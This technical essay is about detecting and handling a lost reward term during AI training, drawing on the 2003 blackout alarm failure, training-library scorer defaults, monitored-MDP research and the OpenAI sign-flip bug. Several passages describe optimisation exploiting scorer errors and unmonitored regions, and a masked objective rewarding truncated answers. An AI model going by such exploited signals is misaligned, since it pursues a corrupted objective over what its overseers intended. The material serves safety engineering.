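FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, lost its control-room alarms on 14 August 2003, the day of a major blackout in the United States and Canada. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the last valid alarm came in at 14:14, after which the alarm software stalled. The control system went on collecting valid data about the grid, but it had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. The operators depended on alarms to notice changes, and they took the silence to mean that conditions were satisfactory.

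The main server failed at 14:41. The backup took over all its software, including the stalled software, and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the company's IT staff, who had the main server running again by 15:08. Its startup diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, and the IT staff learned this only when an operator told them at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm.

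By then three high-voltage lines had shut down after touching overgrown trees. A neighbouring company had phoned about an earlier fault on one of them, but the operator dismissed the information, which didn't match anything on FirstEnergy's own system. The pens on the control room's paper charts had also been drawing the last valid measurement as a flat line, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. Working alarms would have given the operators a chance to respond, but might not have prevented the blackout, which the Task Force also attributes to several other causes, including poor tree trimming.

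### Checks for a training run

A training run can include checks for a lost term that don't rely on the scorer to report its own faults. The table shows how five such checks perform on the forms of loss described earlier.

| Check | No value arrives | An old value repeats | A plausible but false value arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and watchdog timer | Caught if the scorer has stopped | Caught if the scorer has stopped | Missed |
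| Timestamp | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Share of samples scored | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Variance of the term | Caught if a constant fills the gap | Caught | Usually missed |
| Known-answer test | Caught | Caught | Often caught |

A heartbeat is a regular message that shows a component is running. A watchdog timer restarts its countdown whenever the message arrives, and raises an alarm or stops the run if the countdown reaches zero. FirstEnergy's diagnostics show that checking only whether a process is running is a weak test. A stronger design resets the timer only when the scorer finishes a piece of work, such as returning a valid score. If a signal is normally silent, the system has to create that work by sending tests. A test alarm every minute would probably have exposed FirstEnergy's stalled software within a minute or two.

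Timestamps should record when the sensor took the measurement. If a later program adds the timestamp when it forwards each value, a repeated old value will look new. In training, a sample number is often more useful than a clock time. The score for answer 417 should carry the number 417, so that the score for answer 416 can't take its place.

To measure the share of samples scored, the program has to count valid scores before it fills any gaps, because afterwards the share is always 100 percent. It should also calculate the share separately for each type of sample. Suppose a batch has 1,000 answers, 40 of which involve browsing the web, and the judge times out on 30 of those 40. The overall share is 97 percent, but only 25 percent of the browsing answers have a score.

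A term's variance across samples falls to zero when a sensor freezes or a program enters the same default every time. It also falls to zero when a model has learned to avoid everything the term penalises, so a check for zero variance can raise a false alarm when training has succeeded.

A known-answer test can distinguish a missing value from a true zero. The program gives the scorer an input whose correct penalty the designers know, then compares the scorer's output with that penalty. For a robot whose damage score comes from camera images, a picture of a collapsed shelf should score 8 and a picture of an intact one should score 0. The test needs both pictures, because a term stuck at 0 would give the right score for the intact shelf, and a term stuck at 8 would give the right score for the collapsed one. The trainer must leave these inputs out of the learning update.

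Test inputs should follow the same route as real ones. The left altimeter on flight 1951 passed its self-test after the crash, but that test ran inside the altimeter's computer. Investigators never found a single root cause for the false heights. Intermittent faults are also hard to catch. If a scorer fails at random on one call in eight, ten test inputs will all pass about 26 percent of the time (0.875¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). It takes 35 tests to bring that below 1 percent. If the fault affects only certain inputs, even 35 tests may miss it unless some resemble those inputs.

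### Detection delay and false alarms

A check that reacts to the first missing reading will also react to brief, harmless interruptions. For industrial sensors, Instrumentation Tools' *What is NAMUR NE43?*, a forum post, explains that a fault current should last at least four seconds before the control system treats it as a sensor fault.

Suppose a training run takes one damage reading per update for 100,000 updates, and a healthy sensor misses 2 percent of its readings at random. The program raises an alarm after k misses in a row. A streak has to start after a successful reading, so the expected number of false alarms is about

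100,000 × 0.98 × 0.02ᵏ.

Waiting longer also lets more bad updates through. The last column uses the adaptive weight from the previous section, which starts at 5 and falls by 0.25 with each false zero.

| Misses before the alarm (k) | Expected false alarms | Weight lost in a real outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,960 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 39 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1 |

Waiting for three misses looks like a good compromise only because the calculation assumes that misses are independent. Real misses tend to come in bursts, for example when a server is overloaded. Suppose the sensor still misses 2 percent of readings overall, but each miss has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. The run then contains about 1,000 streaks, and half of the remaining streaks continue at each further update, so waiting for k misses gives 1,000 × 0.5ᵏ⁻¹ false alarms. That is 250 false alarms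 for three misses, and k has to reach 11 before the number falls below one. By then a real outage would have cut the weight by 2.75, more than half. Designers should therefore measure how long streaks last in a healthy run before they set k.

Counting consecutive misses works poorly for partial outages. If a fault makes the sensor miss one reading in eight at random, three misses in a row take about 580 updates to appear on average. Counting all the misses in the last 200 updates would reveal the fault sooner, because a healthy sensor would miss about 4 readings and the faulty one about 25.

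The program can use different thresholds for different actions. Freezing the penalty weight takes little work and is easy to undo, so the program can do it at the first miss. It can wait for a longer streak of misses before messaging an engineer.

### Scorer timeouts in current training software

VeRL-Omni, a library for training models that generate images and audio, can send each output to a scorer on another machine. According to *Using an External HTTP Scorer Service* (2026), the program waits up to 120 seconds for a reply, then tries twice more with the same limit, pausing for half a second before the first retry and one second before the second. A dead connection can therefore take about six minutes to register as a failure. Some errors, such as a malformed reply, count as failures immediately.

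When a score is missing, training stops if the scorer's "required" setting is true. If the setting is false, which is the default, the program enters a score of 0 and continues. Scores typically run from 0 to 1, so an image with a missing score gets the worst mark, or the best one if the score is a penalty. Each scorer has its own setting, so a designer can make a safety term required and leave a less important one optional. The library's audio client also rejects any score that isn't a finite number, which keeps NaN out of the reward.

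A long timeout doesn't necessarily lengthen the exposure window. *DistRS* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trainer can't start its learning update until the reward service has returned results for the whole batch. Waiting wastes computing time, but the trainer learns nothing wrong until a default value goes into the update.

One system scores programs written by a language model. Compiling normally takes around 50 seconds, and running the program takes a few more. If compiling exceeds 120 seconds or running exceeds 60, the service stops the job and gives it a negative reward. This makes sense because the program itself often causes the timeout, for instance when it contains an infinite loop. But an overloaded machine could also cause a timeout, and the model would still be penalised. Running a program that is known to work alongside the others would help distinguish the two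 causes.

Example code can also hide a missing score, and programmers often copy it. *Reward Loop* (Ding, 2026), a guide to the training library verl, includes an example that requests a score from a judge model and enters 0 if the reply doesn't end with a whole number. A garbled reply therefore silently becomes a zero, although an unreachable judge would still raise an error because the request is outside this safeguard. Another example in the guide has no such safeguard, so a garbled reply would cause an error. The documentation for verifiers includes an example called "safe_reward" that catches any error in the scoring code, prints a message and returns 0.0, so someone would have to read the printed output to learn that the score was missing.

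### A failed download that set every reward to zero

LiveRL's *Rewards & Throughput*, a troubleshooting guide for reinforcement learning on language models, describes a complete loss of this kind. The model was learning to solve software engineering tasks, and a grader tested its solutions. The grader needed code that each task's container (an isolated environment for running a program) downloaded from GitHub, but on one computing platform the containers had no access to GitHub.

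The download failed with an error code, but the software managing the containers logged a warning and carried on. The code folder stayed empty, so the grader couldn't load a file it needed, and the test script ended with an error. The script's result file then recorded a reward of 0, the same as for a wrong solution. Every reward in the run was 0.0, and the model learned nothing.

Several of the checks would have missed this because the grader was running, its results were fresh, and every solution had a score. The reward variance would have been zero, but that can also happen early in training, when a model fails every task. A known-answer test would have exposed the fault at once, because a correct reference solution would also have scored 0.

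LiveRL fixed this by putting the code on shared storage in advance, so the containers no longer had to download it. The guide recommends confirming that the file is present and that rewards are no longer all zero. The run's failure to learn revealed the problem, but that sign would have been missing if the grader had supplied only a side term of the objective.

### Choosing a rule for missing data in advance

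Monitoring software can make designers choose how to interpret a missing reading. Amazon CloudWatch, which tracks measurements from computer systems and raises alarms when they cross a limit, offers four settings for this. The table combines AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* with the advice in AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation*. The last column assumes that an alarm examines the five latest readings and all are missing.

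| Setting | How the alarm treats a gap | Suitable for | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| notBreaching | As a good reading | Error counts that appear only when errors occur | OK |
| breaching | As a bad reading | Heartbeats | ALARM |
| ignore | Keeps its current state | Alarms that should remember their last state | No change |
| missing (the default) | As missing | Measurements that should always arrive | INSUFFICIENT_DATA |

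For an alarm on the robot's damage, the "notBreaching" setting would amount to filling in a zero, and "ignore" would resemble holding the last value. The default setting gives missing data its own state, whereas VeRL-Omni gives it a score of 0 by default. The separate state is useful only if a person or program is set up to respond to it.

Even the "breaching" setting, which counts missing readings as bad, doesn't trigger an alarm immediately. According to AWS, CloudWatch looks back for real readings before it fills any gaps. In its example, an alarm that needs three bad readings stays at OK while one of the latest five is good. With a reading due every five minutes, the alarm would start about 25 minutes after the last good reading.

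The right setting also depends on what the alarm triggers. For alarms that stop or restart a cloud server, AWS recommends the "missing" setting and acting only in the ALARM state, because reports can stop while the server is healthy.

CloudWatch can override the designer's setting for missing data when a single alarm watches several series of measurements, such as one from each of eight reward servers. If one series disappears, CloudWatch sets the status of that series to OK, and it applies the designer's setting only if all the series disappear. A failed reward server would therefore count as healthy as long as any of the others kept reporting. To catch the failure, the designers would need a separate alarm on the number of servers still sending data.

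## Can an old reading or an estimate stand in for the lost term?

A substitute for the damage reading keeps the storeroom robot careful only if it is higher for reckless work than for careful work. A single constant fails this condition because it is the same for both. Old readings, learned estimates and worst-case values can all meet it in some circumstances. Masking instead trains the robot only on the samples that still have a reading.

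### Holding the last reading

The simplest form of holding keeps only the last reading. If the sensor fails during careful work, that reading is 0, and the program is in effect zero-filling from then on. A better version stores the last reading for each way of working. For the robot these are 0, 2 and 8, which restore the original scores of 6, 4 and −6. This works as long as the robot has tried all three and conditions stay the same. Readings from a room full of empty boxes, where even reckless work breaks nothing, would lead the robot to work recklessly among glass jars.

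Control engineers have analysed holding more closely, though for a different problem. *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) studies a controller that sends commands to a machine over an unreliable link. When a command fails to arrive, the machine can either apply a command of zero or repeat the previous one. Only the command is lost in this problem, and the objective stays intact throughout.

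In the simplest version of the model, the machine has a deviation x from its target, and each step changes it to

next x = a × x + command.

With a = 1.2, the deviation grows by 20 percent per step if nobody corrects it. The cost is the sum of the squared deviations over time, starting from a deviation of 1. If each command has a probability p of getting lost, and each strategy uses the best fixed rule for setting its commands, the costs are

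zeroing: 1 / (1 − pa²)

holding: (1 − p²a²) / (1 − pa²)².

When half the commands get lost, the penalty is about 3.6 with zeroing and about 8.2 with holding. With zeroing, the first command that arrives can cancel the whole deviation, and zero is then the right command. Holding would repeat that large correction if the next command were lost, and the machine would overshoot. The best holding controller therefore uses much weaker commands, 0.375 times the deviation instead of 1.2 times.

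Holding can do better than zeroing when large commands are heavily penalised and losses are rare. If the penalty also includes ten times the square of each command, and only 10 percent of commands get lost, Schenato's equations give a total of about 7.4 for holding and 7.8 for zeroing. Good commands then change slowly, so the previous one is usually close to the right one. Zeroing does better again as losses approach 69 percent, the point beyond which neither strategy can stabilise this machine. Schenato concludes that neither strategy is always better.

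These figures don't transfer to a lost term, because a command of zero makes the machine do nothing, whereas a penalty of zero records that an action did no harm. But in both cases an old number is useful for as long as the right number stays close to it. A reading of how full the robot's waste bin is might be usable for an hour, while a damage reading can be wrong by the time the robot reaches the next shelf. A program that holds readings should therefore give each one an expiry time, after which it treats the term as missing.

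### Masking and the reason a reading is missing

Masking avoids inventing a value but assumes that the remaining samples are representative. Whether they are depends on why the others have no reading. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard statistical distinction to reinforcement learning. Data is missing at random if the recorded information, such as the situation and the action, fully accounts for the chance of a gap, and missing not at random if that chance also depends on the unrecorded value.

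The first term is slightly misleading, because a sensor that fails more often during quick work can still satisfy it. Suppose quick work does 0 damage at half the shelves and 4 at the other half. Its average damage is then 2, and its score is 8 − 4 = 4.

| When the sensor fails during quick work | Readings that remain | Average damage | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 and 4 | 2 | 4 |
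| At half the shelves, regardless of damage | 0 and 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Whenever the damage is 4 | Only 0 | 0 | 8 |

In the last case quick work appears to beat careful work, which scores 6, and masking has done no better than zero-filling.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, standard estimates of a policy's value stay unbiased when data is missing at random but can be biased when it isn't. In their example, viewers rate only the films they enjoy. The records may then contain only five-star ratings for both comedy and horror, and a recommender system would estimate that viewers like the two equally. The recorded data alone can't show whether the missing data is missing at random, so someone has to find out how the gaps arise, for instance by testing whether a hard knock disables the damage sensor.

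Their analysis concerns a fixed policy judged from stored records. A policy that is still learning complicates this because each update can change how often readings go missing.

### Masking truncated answers

Training runs for language models show this effect. A model that reasons at length sometimes reaches the token limit before it finishes, and the program cuts off its answer. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system, built by ByteDance and university partners, that initially penalized these truncated answers. Excluding them from the training loss instead raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36 percent. The paper's explanation is that a penalty for length alone also punishes sound reasoning.

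This shows that masking can be better than a misleading value, but not that it is as good as a correct one. Later in the same series of changes, the developers also added a penalty that grows gradually as an answer nears the limit, and the score rose from 38 to 41.

*VL Norm* (2025), however, tested masking on a smaller model that solves number puzzles and found no benefit. The masked run produced the longest answers of the runs compared, probably because masking removed the penalty for overlong answers.

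In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) found a more serious version of the same problem. They trained two networks together, a policy that writes the answers and a critic that predicts the reward. The policy learns from the difference between the actual reward and the critic's prediction. When they masked truncated answers for both networks on a set of programming problems, the average reward of the finished answers rose. But the share of truncated answers approached 100 percent, so the average reward across all answers stayed low.

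Their derivation explains why. With an accurate critic, masking in both networks changes the goal from the average reward to the average reward among finished answers:

total reward of finished answers / number of finished answers.

Finishing fewer answers can raise this ratio. Suppose one policy finishes 90 percent of its answers and averages a reward of 0.5 on them, another finishes 10 percent and averages 0.8, and unfinished answers earn nothing. The first policy's overall average is 0.45 and the second's is 0.08, but the second scores higher under the masked objective.

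Zhou and colleagues got better results by masking truncated answers for the policy only. The critic still learns from every answer, so it predicts lower rewards for problems where the model often runs out of space. Finished answers to those problems then tend to score above the prediction, which encourages the model to finish. This was the most stable of the three approaches they compared, although truncation still spiked late in the run.

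That repair requires a reward for the truncated answers, which the experiment had. After a real loss, neither network has a value to learn from. The bias would still occur in a partial outage. If the robot's trainer masks every sample without a damage reading, it optimises the score only for the work that the sensor measured. In a complete outage, masking leaves no samples, and learning stops until the readings return. The trainer may also be able to store the samples and score them later.

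### Separating the true reward from the observed one

A learned estimate should target the value the term would have had if the system had computed it. Parisi and colleagues' monitored Markov decision process defines this target precisely. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the chances of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action.

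The monitored version separates the reward that the environment generates from what the agent observes. A monitor, such as a human supervisor or a set of sensors, either passes on the true reward or returns the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved" and is distinct from zero. The monitor has its own state, such as on or off, which the agent's actions may affect, and using it may incur a penalty. The agent's goal is to maximise the true rewards, including those it never sees, minus any monitoring penalties.

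Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The owner would have objected, so the spill counts against the robot even though no feedback arrives. An agent that receives ⊥ instead of a reward shouldn't conclude that all behaviour is equally good.

Work on these models generally assumes a truthful monitor, which returns either the correct reward or ⊥, meaning that no reward was observed. This assumption excludes frozen readings and plausible but false values, so the results apply to a lost term only after some check has detected the loss.

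Some of these problems have no guaranteed solution. If the agent can never observe certain rewards, two environments may look identical to it but require different behaviour. If it never observes any reward, any policy might be the best one.

### The plant-watering experiments

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) compares ways of handling unobserved rewards in a simulated room. A robot moves around a 10-by-10 grid with eight plants. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for pouring water on the floor. Plants dry out at random, and each episode lasts 100 steps.

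All the agents learned with the same kind of neural network, which estimates the long-term value of each action. They differed in what they did with ⊥:

- One agent replaced it with zero.
- Another ignored it, learning only from steps with an observed reward. This is masking.
- A third trained a reward model, a second network that predicts the reward from the state and action, and learned from its predictions.

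In the first experiment, the robot could ask for monitoring, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. The best behaviour is to ask for long enough to learn the rules and then stop. In the second experiment, monitoring was free but covered only the left half of the room. The third kept this setup and added four cacti on the right. The robot received a penalty of 1 for watering a cactus but never saw it.

| Method | Monitoring on request | Only the left half monitored | Cacti in the unmonitored half |
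|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-filling | Asks all the time | Waters only the left half and often spills water | Waters neither plants nor cacti on the right; spills water |
| Ignoring | Asks whenever it waters | Waters the left half and part of the right | Waters plants less reliably and spills more than the reward-model agent |
| Reward model | Soon stops asking; close to the best possible result | Waters both halves about equally | Waters cacti about as often as plants |

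The zero-filling agent in the first experiment behaved as it did because it counts a missing reward as 0. Watering a dry plant has a true value of 1, but it appears to be worth 0 without monitoring and is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 with it. On a measure of the reward collected over training, the best settings for each method gave 20.0 for the reward model, 14.3 for zero-filling and −0.9 for ignoring.

The half-room result is the best evidence here that an estimate can replace a missing signal. No method can guarantee correct behaviour in the unmonitored right half, because the agent never sees a reward there. The reward model succeeded because plants look and behave the same on both sides. Its average squared error was almost the same in both halves, with a ratio of 1.004.

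The cacti had a different code in the robot's input, but the reward model had not been trained on any penalty for that code and predicted the reward it had learned for plants. Zero-filling happened to do less harm to the cacti, because zero is closer to −1 than the model's prediction was and gave the agent no reason to water anything on the right.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure this failure with the same ratio of errors and get about two billion. The figure is a poor measure of severity because it divides an ordinary error on cacti by a near-zero error on monitored plants, so it would keep growing as the model became more accurate on those plants. An engineer who checked the reward model only against available readings would have found it nearly perfect.

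### Using disagreement between models

One way to catch such errors is to train many reward models from different random starting points. Their predictions should match where they have data but may differ elsewhere. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with 500 models in a simulated botanical garden. The monitored half had ordinary plants and cacti, so the training data included a penalty for watering some kinds of plant. The unmonitored half also had four plants of an unfamiliar type.

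The method repeatedly draws 10 of the 500 models at random, ranks their predictions and averages the lowest k. With k = 10 it averages all 10 predictions, and with k = 1 it uses only the lowest, most pessimistic prediction. The table gives the average number of waterings per episode over 30 runs. The three-number codes describe a plant's type to the robot. Ordinary plants are 1,1,0 and cacti are 0,1,1.

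| Plant | One reward model | Average of 10 | Lowest 5 of 10 | Lowest 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Unfamiliar, code 1,0,0 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar, code 1,1,1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The agent with one reward model watered the 1,0,0 plants about as often as ordinary ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that this code looked like a "super-plant" because it is the exact opposite of a cactus. The cautious agents watered these plants far less and still looked after the ordinary ones. None of the agents watered the other three unfamiliar types more than about once in a hundred episodes.

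Most of the improvement came from using several models rather than from pessimism. Averaging 10 models cut the waterings from 4.01 with a single model to 1.23, and taking the lowest prediction instead of the average cut them to 0.75. The size of the first drop is uncertain because the 95 percent interval for the single model runs from 0.81 to 8.02.

Comparing the models' predictions helps only if the predictions differ. If the 500 models had been trained only on ordinary plants, as in the cactus experiment, they might all have predicted a reward for watering a cactus. Similarly, the storeroom robot needs examples of damage to estimate damage, and it would have collected almost none if it had worked carefully until the sensor failed.

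### Inferring the missing value from what happened next

Harm often leaves traces that the system can still observe. If the damage sensor fails as a shelf collapses, the next camera image may show the debris. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses this idea to correct for rewards that are missing not at random.

An ordinary estimate learns the average reward among the samples that have one. If high damage tends to disable the sensor, that average is too favourable, and filling the gaps with it spreads the error. Wei and colleagues instead look for a function b of the state, the action and the next state that satisfies

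average of b, given the true reward, state and action = the true reward.

The program learns b from samples with a reward and applies it to those without one. The correction works under the assumption that the chance of a reading going missing depends only on the true reward, the state and the action. The next state then depends on the reward in the same way in both groups. In the storeroom, damage of 4 must leave the same kind of debris whether or not the sensor recorded it.

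In their simulations, leaving out the missing rewards produced an error that more data didn't remove, and ordinary estimation amplified the bias. Their own method had the smallest error with 20, 40 and 80 percent of the rewards missing. They also tested it on hospital records of 13,943 patients with sepsis, after deliberately removing rewards, and it again came closest to the result calculated from the full data.

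The method works only if the next state carries enough information about the reward and every level of reward has some chance of appearing in the records. If the sensor fails every time damage reaches 4, the program has no examples from which to learn how damage of 4 affects the next state. A complete outage also breaks the second condition, unless the program learned b beforehand and circumstances haven't changed since. The experiments measured how accurately the method evaluates a given policy, and optimising a policy against the method's output would be a harder test.

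### Assuming the worst

If no reliable estimate exists, the system can assume the worst value the term could take. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to rewards that an agent has never observed. In its example, an agent knows that one path leads to gold bars and another to a snake. A third path leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The agent assumes the third path leads to a snake and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

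Pessimism can also stop an agent from discovering rewards it could have observed. One algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, the agent tries to observe rewards it has never seen. In the others, it acts on what it knows and assumes that every reward it has still never seen has the lowest possible value.

The designers choose a tolerance and an acceptable probability of failure. The algorithm then guarantees that, except with that probability, the agent's policy is within the tolerance of the best worst-case return at all but a limited number of steps. That number grows with the size of the problem and as observable rewards become harder to observe. The true return can't be lower than the worst-case return, because the hidden rewards can't be lower than the minimum.

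In a small grid world where some squares carried a hidden 10-point penalty, Kazemipour and colleagues' agent learned to avoid those squares and reach the treasure. It learned this even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5 percent of the time, though more slowly. An earlier algorithm, which started with random guesses about those squares, kept visiting them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would eventually have succeeded too if its initial guesses had been pessimistic. Across 48 benchmark tasks, their algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

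The hidden squares in that test did have the lowest possible reward, so the agent lost nothing by being pessimistic. It would have lost more if some of them had contained treasure.

For the storeroom robot, the worst possible damage is 8. Suppose the designers know from earlier work that the careful way of working does no damage, but have no usable readings for the other two ways.

| Way of working | Task value | Score if only careful work has a known damage | Score if none has |
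|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 6 − 0 = 6 | 6 − 16 = −10 |
| Quick | 8 | 8 − 16 = −8 | 8 − 16 = −8 |
| Reckless | 10 | 10 − 16 = −6 | 10 − 16 = −6 |

If the system assumes the worst for missing readings, careful work scores clearly higher than reckless work as long as one value is known. If no values are known, every option gets the same worst-case constant, so reckless work scores higher. Assuming the worst therefore works only if the value of at least one acceptable option doesn't depend on the missing reading. That option could be a way of working with a well-established record, or standing idle.

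Kazemipour and colleagues' rule also covers only rewards that the agent has never observed. If the robot had measured reckless work just once, when it happened to do no harm, the algorithm would use that reading instead of assuming the worst case. To apply pessimism after a term is lost, designers would have to decide which old readings still count.

### From the whole reward to a single term

None of these experiments removed one term from a sum and left the others running. Zero-filling only made the plant-watering robot neglect the unmonitored plants, because its whole reward for them was missing. The plant experiments therefore probably understate the danger of zero-filling a side term while the task value still guides the robot.

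Reward models should transfer better, since a network can learn to predict damage alone as easily as it can predict a whole reward. Its predictions might even be more accurate, because the system still measures task value exactly and the network has less to predict. But its mistakes could matter more, because the remaining terms constantly favour quicker and rougher work, which pushes the robot towards any rough method whose damage the network underestimates.

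In the half-room experiment, the left half kept providing rewards throughout training, so the reward model could keep learning from them. But if the storeroom's only damage sensor fails, no new readings arrive and the estimate stays as it was at that moment.

### Why an estimate wears out

A frozen estimate is most accurate for the behaviour that produced its training data. As the system optimises its score, it tries other behaviour and tends to select options that the estimate overrates. Suppose the robot discovers new ways of working, each with a true score of 0. The damage estimate is correct on average, but its errors for these unfamiliar methods have a standard deviation of 2, which becomes 4 in the score because damage has a weight of 2. Careful work scores 6, so a new method looks better only if the error favours it by at least 1.5 standard deviations. If the errors are independent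 and normally distributed, the chance that at least one new method looks better is as follows:

| New methods considered | Chance that at least one appears to beat careful work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

The estimate is equally accurate in all three rows, but it becomes a less reliable guide because the robot searches harder for a high score. While the sensor is working, a new reading soon shows that the robot has overrated a method. During an outage there are no new readings, so the robot may keep using that method and build on it.

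Mohammedalamen and Bowling saw a different kind of decline when they trained for longer. In the experiment with monitoring on request, the reward-model agent got worse after about 6 million steps and began asking for monitoring again. They suspect that the networks had lost some of their ability to learn. If they are right, even an estimate with access to new readings can deteriorate.

Designers can keep an estimate accurate for longer by keeping the model's behaviour close to the behaviour the estimate was based on. Language-model training often includes a penalty for this, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that training for long reasoning moves a model far from its starting point anyway. It also scores answers with a fixed rule, whose accuracy doesn't decline as the model changes. Because a frozen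 estimate of a side term becomes less accurate as the model changes, a run that depends on one has good reason to keep the penalty and to limit how many updates it makes before confirming the estimate with a real reading.

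## When is halting the right response?

A frozen estimate of the missing term becomes less reliable with every update. A system that halts doesn't need an estimate, because it no longer makes choices that depend on that term. Whether it should halt depends mainly on how halting would affect everything around it.

### De-energise to trip

The railway signal and the spring-loaded gas valve described earlier share a design that process engineers call de-energise to trip, where a trip is an automatic move to the safe state. The process industries generally prefer this design, according to Kenexis, an engineering consultancy. A plant built this way runs only while it receives a working signal, so a cut cable shuts it down just as a deliberate command would.

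The principle also covers lost measurements. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, defines fail-safe equipment as equipment that enters its safe state on certain faults, including the loss of a sensor signal. Sensors don't always fail in the helpful direction, though. Foord and Howard, in *Energise to trip?*, consider a safety function that acts on high readings when a failed transmitter sends a low one. The plant would then mistake a dead transmitter for a low reading, much as zero-filling mistakes a dead damage sensor for undamaged shelves. One remedy is a reverse-acting transmitter, which sends its lowest signal for the highest measurement. For the storeroom robot, the formula would become

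damage = (20 − current) / 2.

With the signal reversed, no damage gives 20 mA and a damage of 8 gives 4 mA. A broken wire gives 0 mA, which the program reads as a damage of 10, so the robot will stop if it has a rule to stop when damage exceeds 4. Foord and Howard warn that reversing the signal creates human and management problems.

Software can apply the same principle by treating each valid reading as permission to do a limited amount of work, such as one training update or one shelf. If no valid reading arrives, the system stops, even if nothing has diagnosed the fault. VeRL-Omni's "required" setting does something similar for a scorer, although it is off by default. A plausible but false reading would still let the system continue.

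All this assumes that stopping is safe. It usually is at oil and gas facilities, according to Lundteigen, but a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water running, and some chemical plants have to let a reaction finish so it doesn't run out of control. An aircraft has to fly on to an airport.

Sometimes the safe action needs power, as when a plant pumps in a chemical to stop a reaction. Engineers may then use the opposite design, energise to trip, with backup batteries or a second communication link. Foord and Howard conclude that this can work but is more complex and easier to get wrong. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* recommends deciding which action makes the plant safe and then designing the trip around it. Designers of an AI system should likewise decide what counts as a safe stop before they write the code that triggers it.

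### What it costs to pause training

Halting is usually the right response during training. A paused run changes nothing in the world and the model keeps the weights it had, so the pause mostly wastes time and computing. Exceptions include a robot that learns on real shelves and a model that is halfway through a task involving an outside service.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRL*, measured what interruptions cost when reinforcement learning on language models runs across many GPUs, the processors that do most of the work. They studied machine failures rather than lost rewards, but a team that shuts down a run because of a lost term would face similar restart costs. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they compared restarting the whole job with restarting only the trainer, the part that updates the model:

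| GPUs | Restarting the whole job | Restarting only the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 256 seconds | 172 seconds |
| 128 | 314 seconds | 177 seconds |
| 256 | 403 seconds | 227 seconds |

The largest full restart used about 29 GPU-hours (256 × 403 / 3,600). A full restart also discards unfinished answers, which the model would have to start again. On a set of software engineering tasks, half the answers took 33 seconds or less, but the slowest 1 percent took more than 17 minutes.

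In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, full restarts added about 20 percent to the training time, compared with less than 5 percent for trainer-only restarts. The experiments were a deliberate stress test with ten faults in 100 training steps. They calculate from Meta's experience with 100,000 GPUs that a 256-GPU cluster would have a fault about every 117 hours. Saving the model after every step, so that little work is lost, held up training for about 3 seconds each time.

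A lost reward term often doesn't require a restart. The program can stay in memory and wait for the scorer, and the GPU time lost then depends on how long the outage lasts. An hour of waiting on 256 GPUs uses 256 GPU-hours, almost nine times as much as the full restart. In a long outage, it would waste less GPU time to save the run, lend the machines to another job and restart later.

The run can also stop learning while other work continues. In some training systems, one group of machines writes answers while another, the trainer, updates the model. Chen and colleagues' design keeps the first group working while the trainer restarts. During a scorer outage, the first group could keep writing answers to be scored later, but only for a limited time, because the answers would come from an increasingly outdated version of the model. In a related test, rewards rose more slowly when the trainer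 learned from answers that were out of step with the model.

Pausing training wastes little compared with training a model on the wrong objective and having to repeat the work, so it is a sensible default when the lost term matters. Pausing prevents further bad updates but doesn't undo those made before the failure was detected, so engineers still have to decide which saved version of the model to resume from.

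### A sign error that ran overnight

An early experiment at OpenAI shows what can happen when nobody is available to stop a run. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to continue fiction in a positive tone. The reward came from a reward model, and a penalty kept the language model close to its original writing style.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from natural language. The training then favoured negative text while still keeping it close to natural language. Reversing this penalty would normally encourage drift, and the paper doesn't explain how the two reversals combined in the code. The human labelers had instructions to give sexually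 explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

This was a reversed term, not a lost one, and a formula in the paper shows the difference. With the penalty working normally, the ideal model writes each text with a probability proportional to

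original probability × e^(reward / β),

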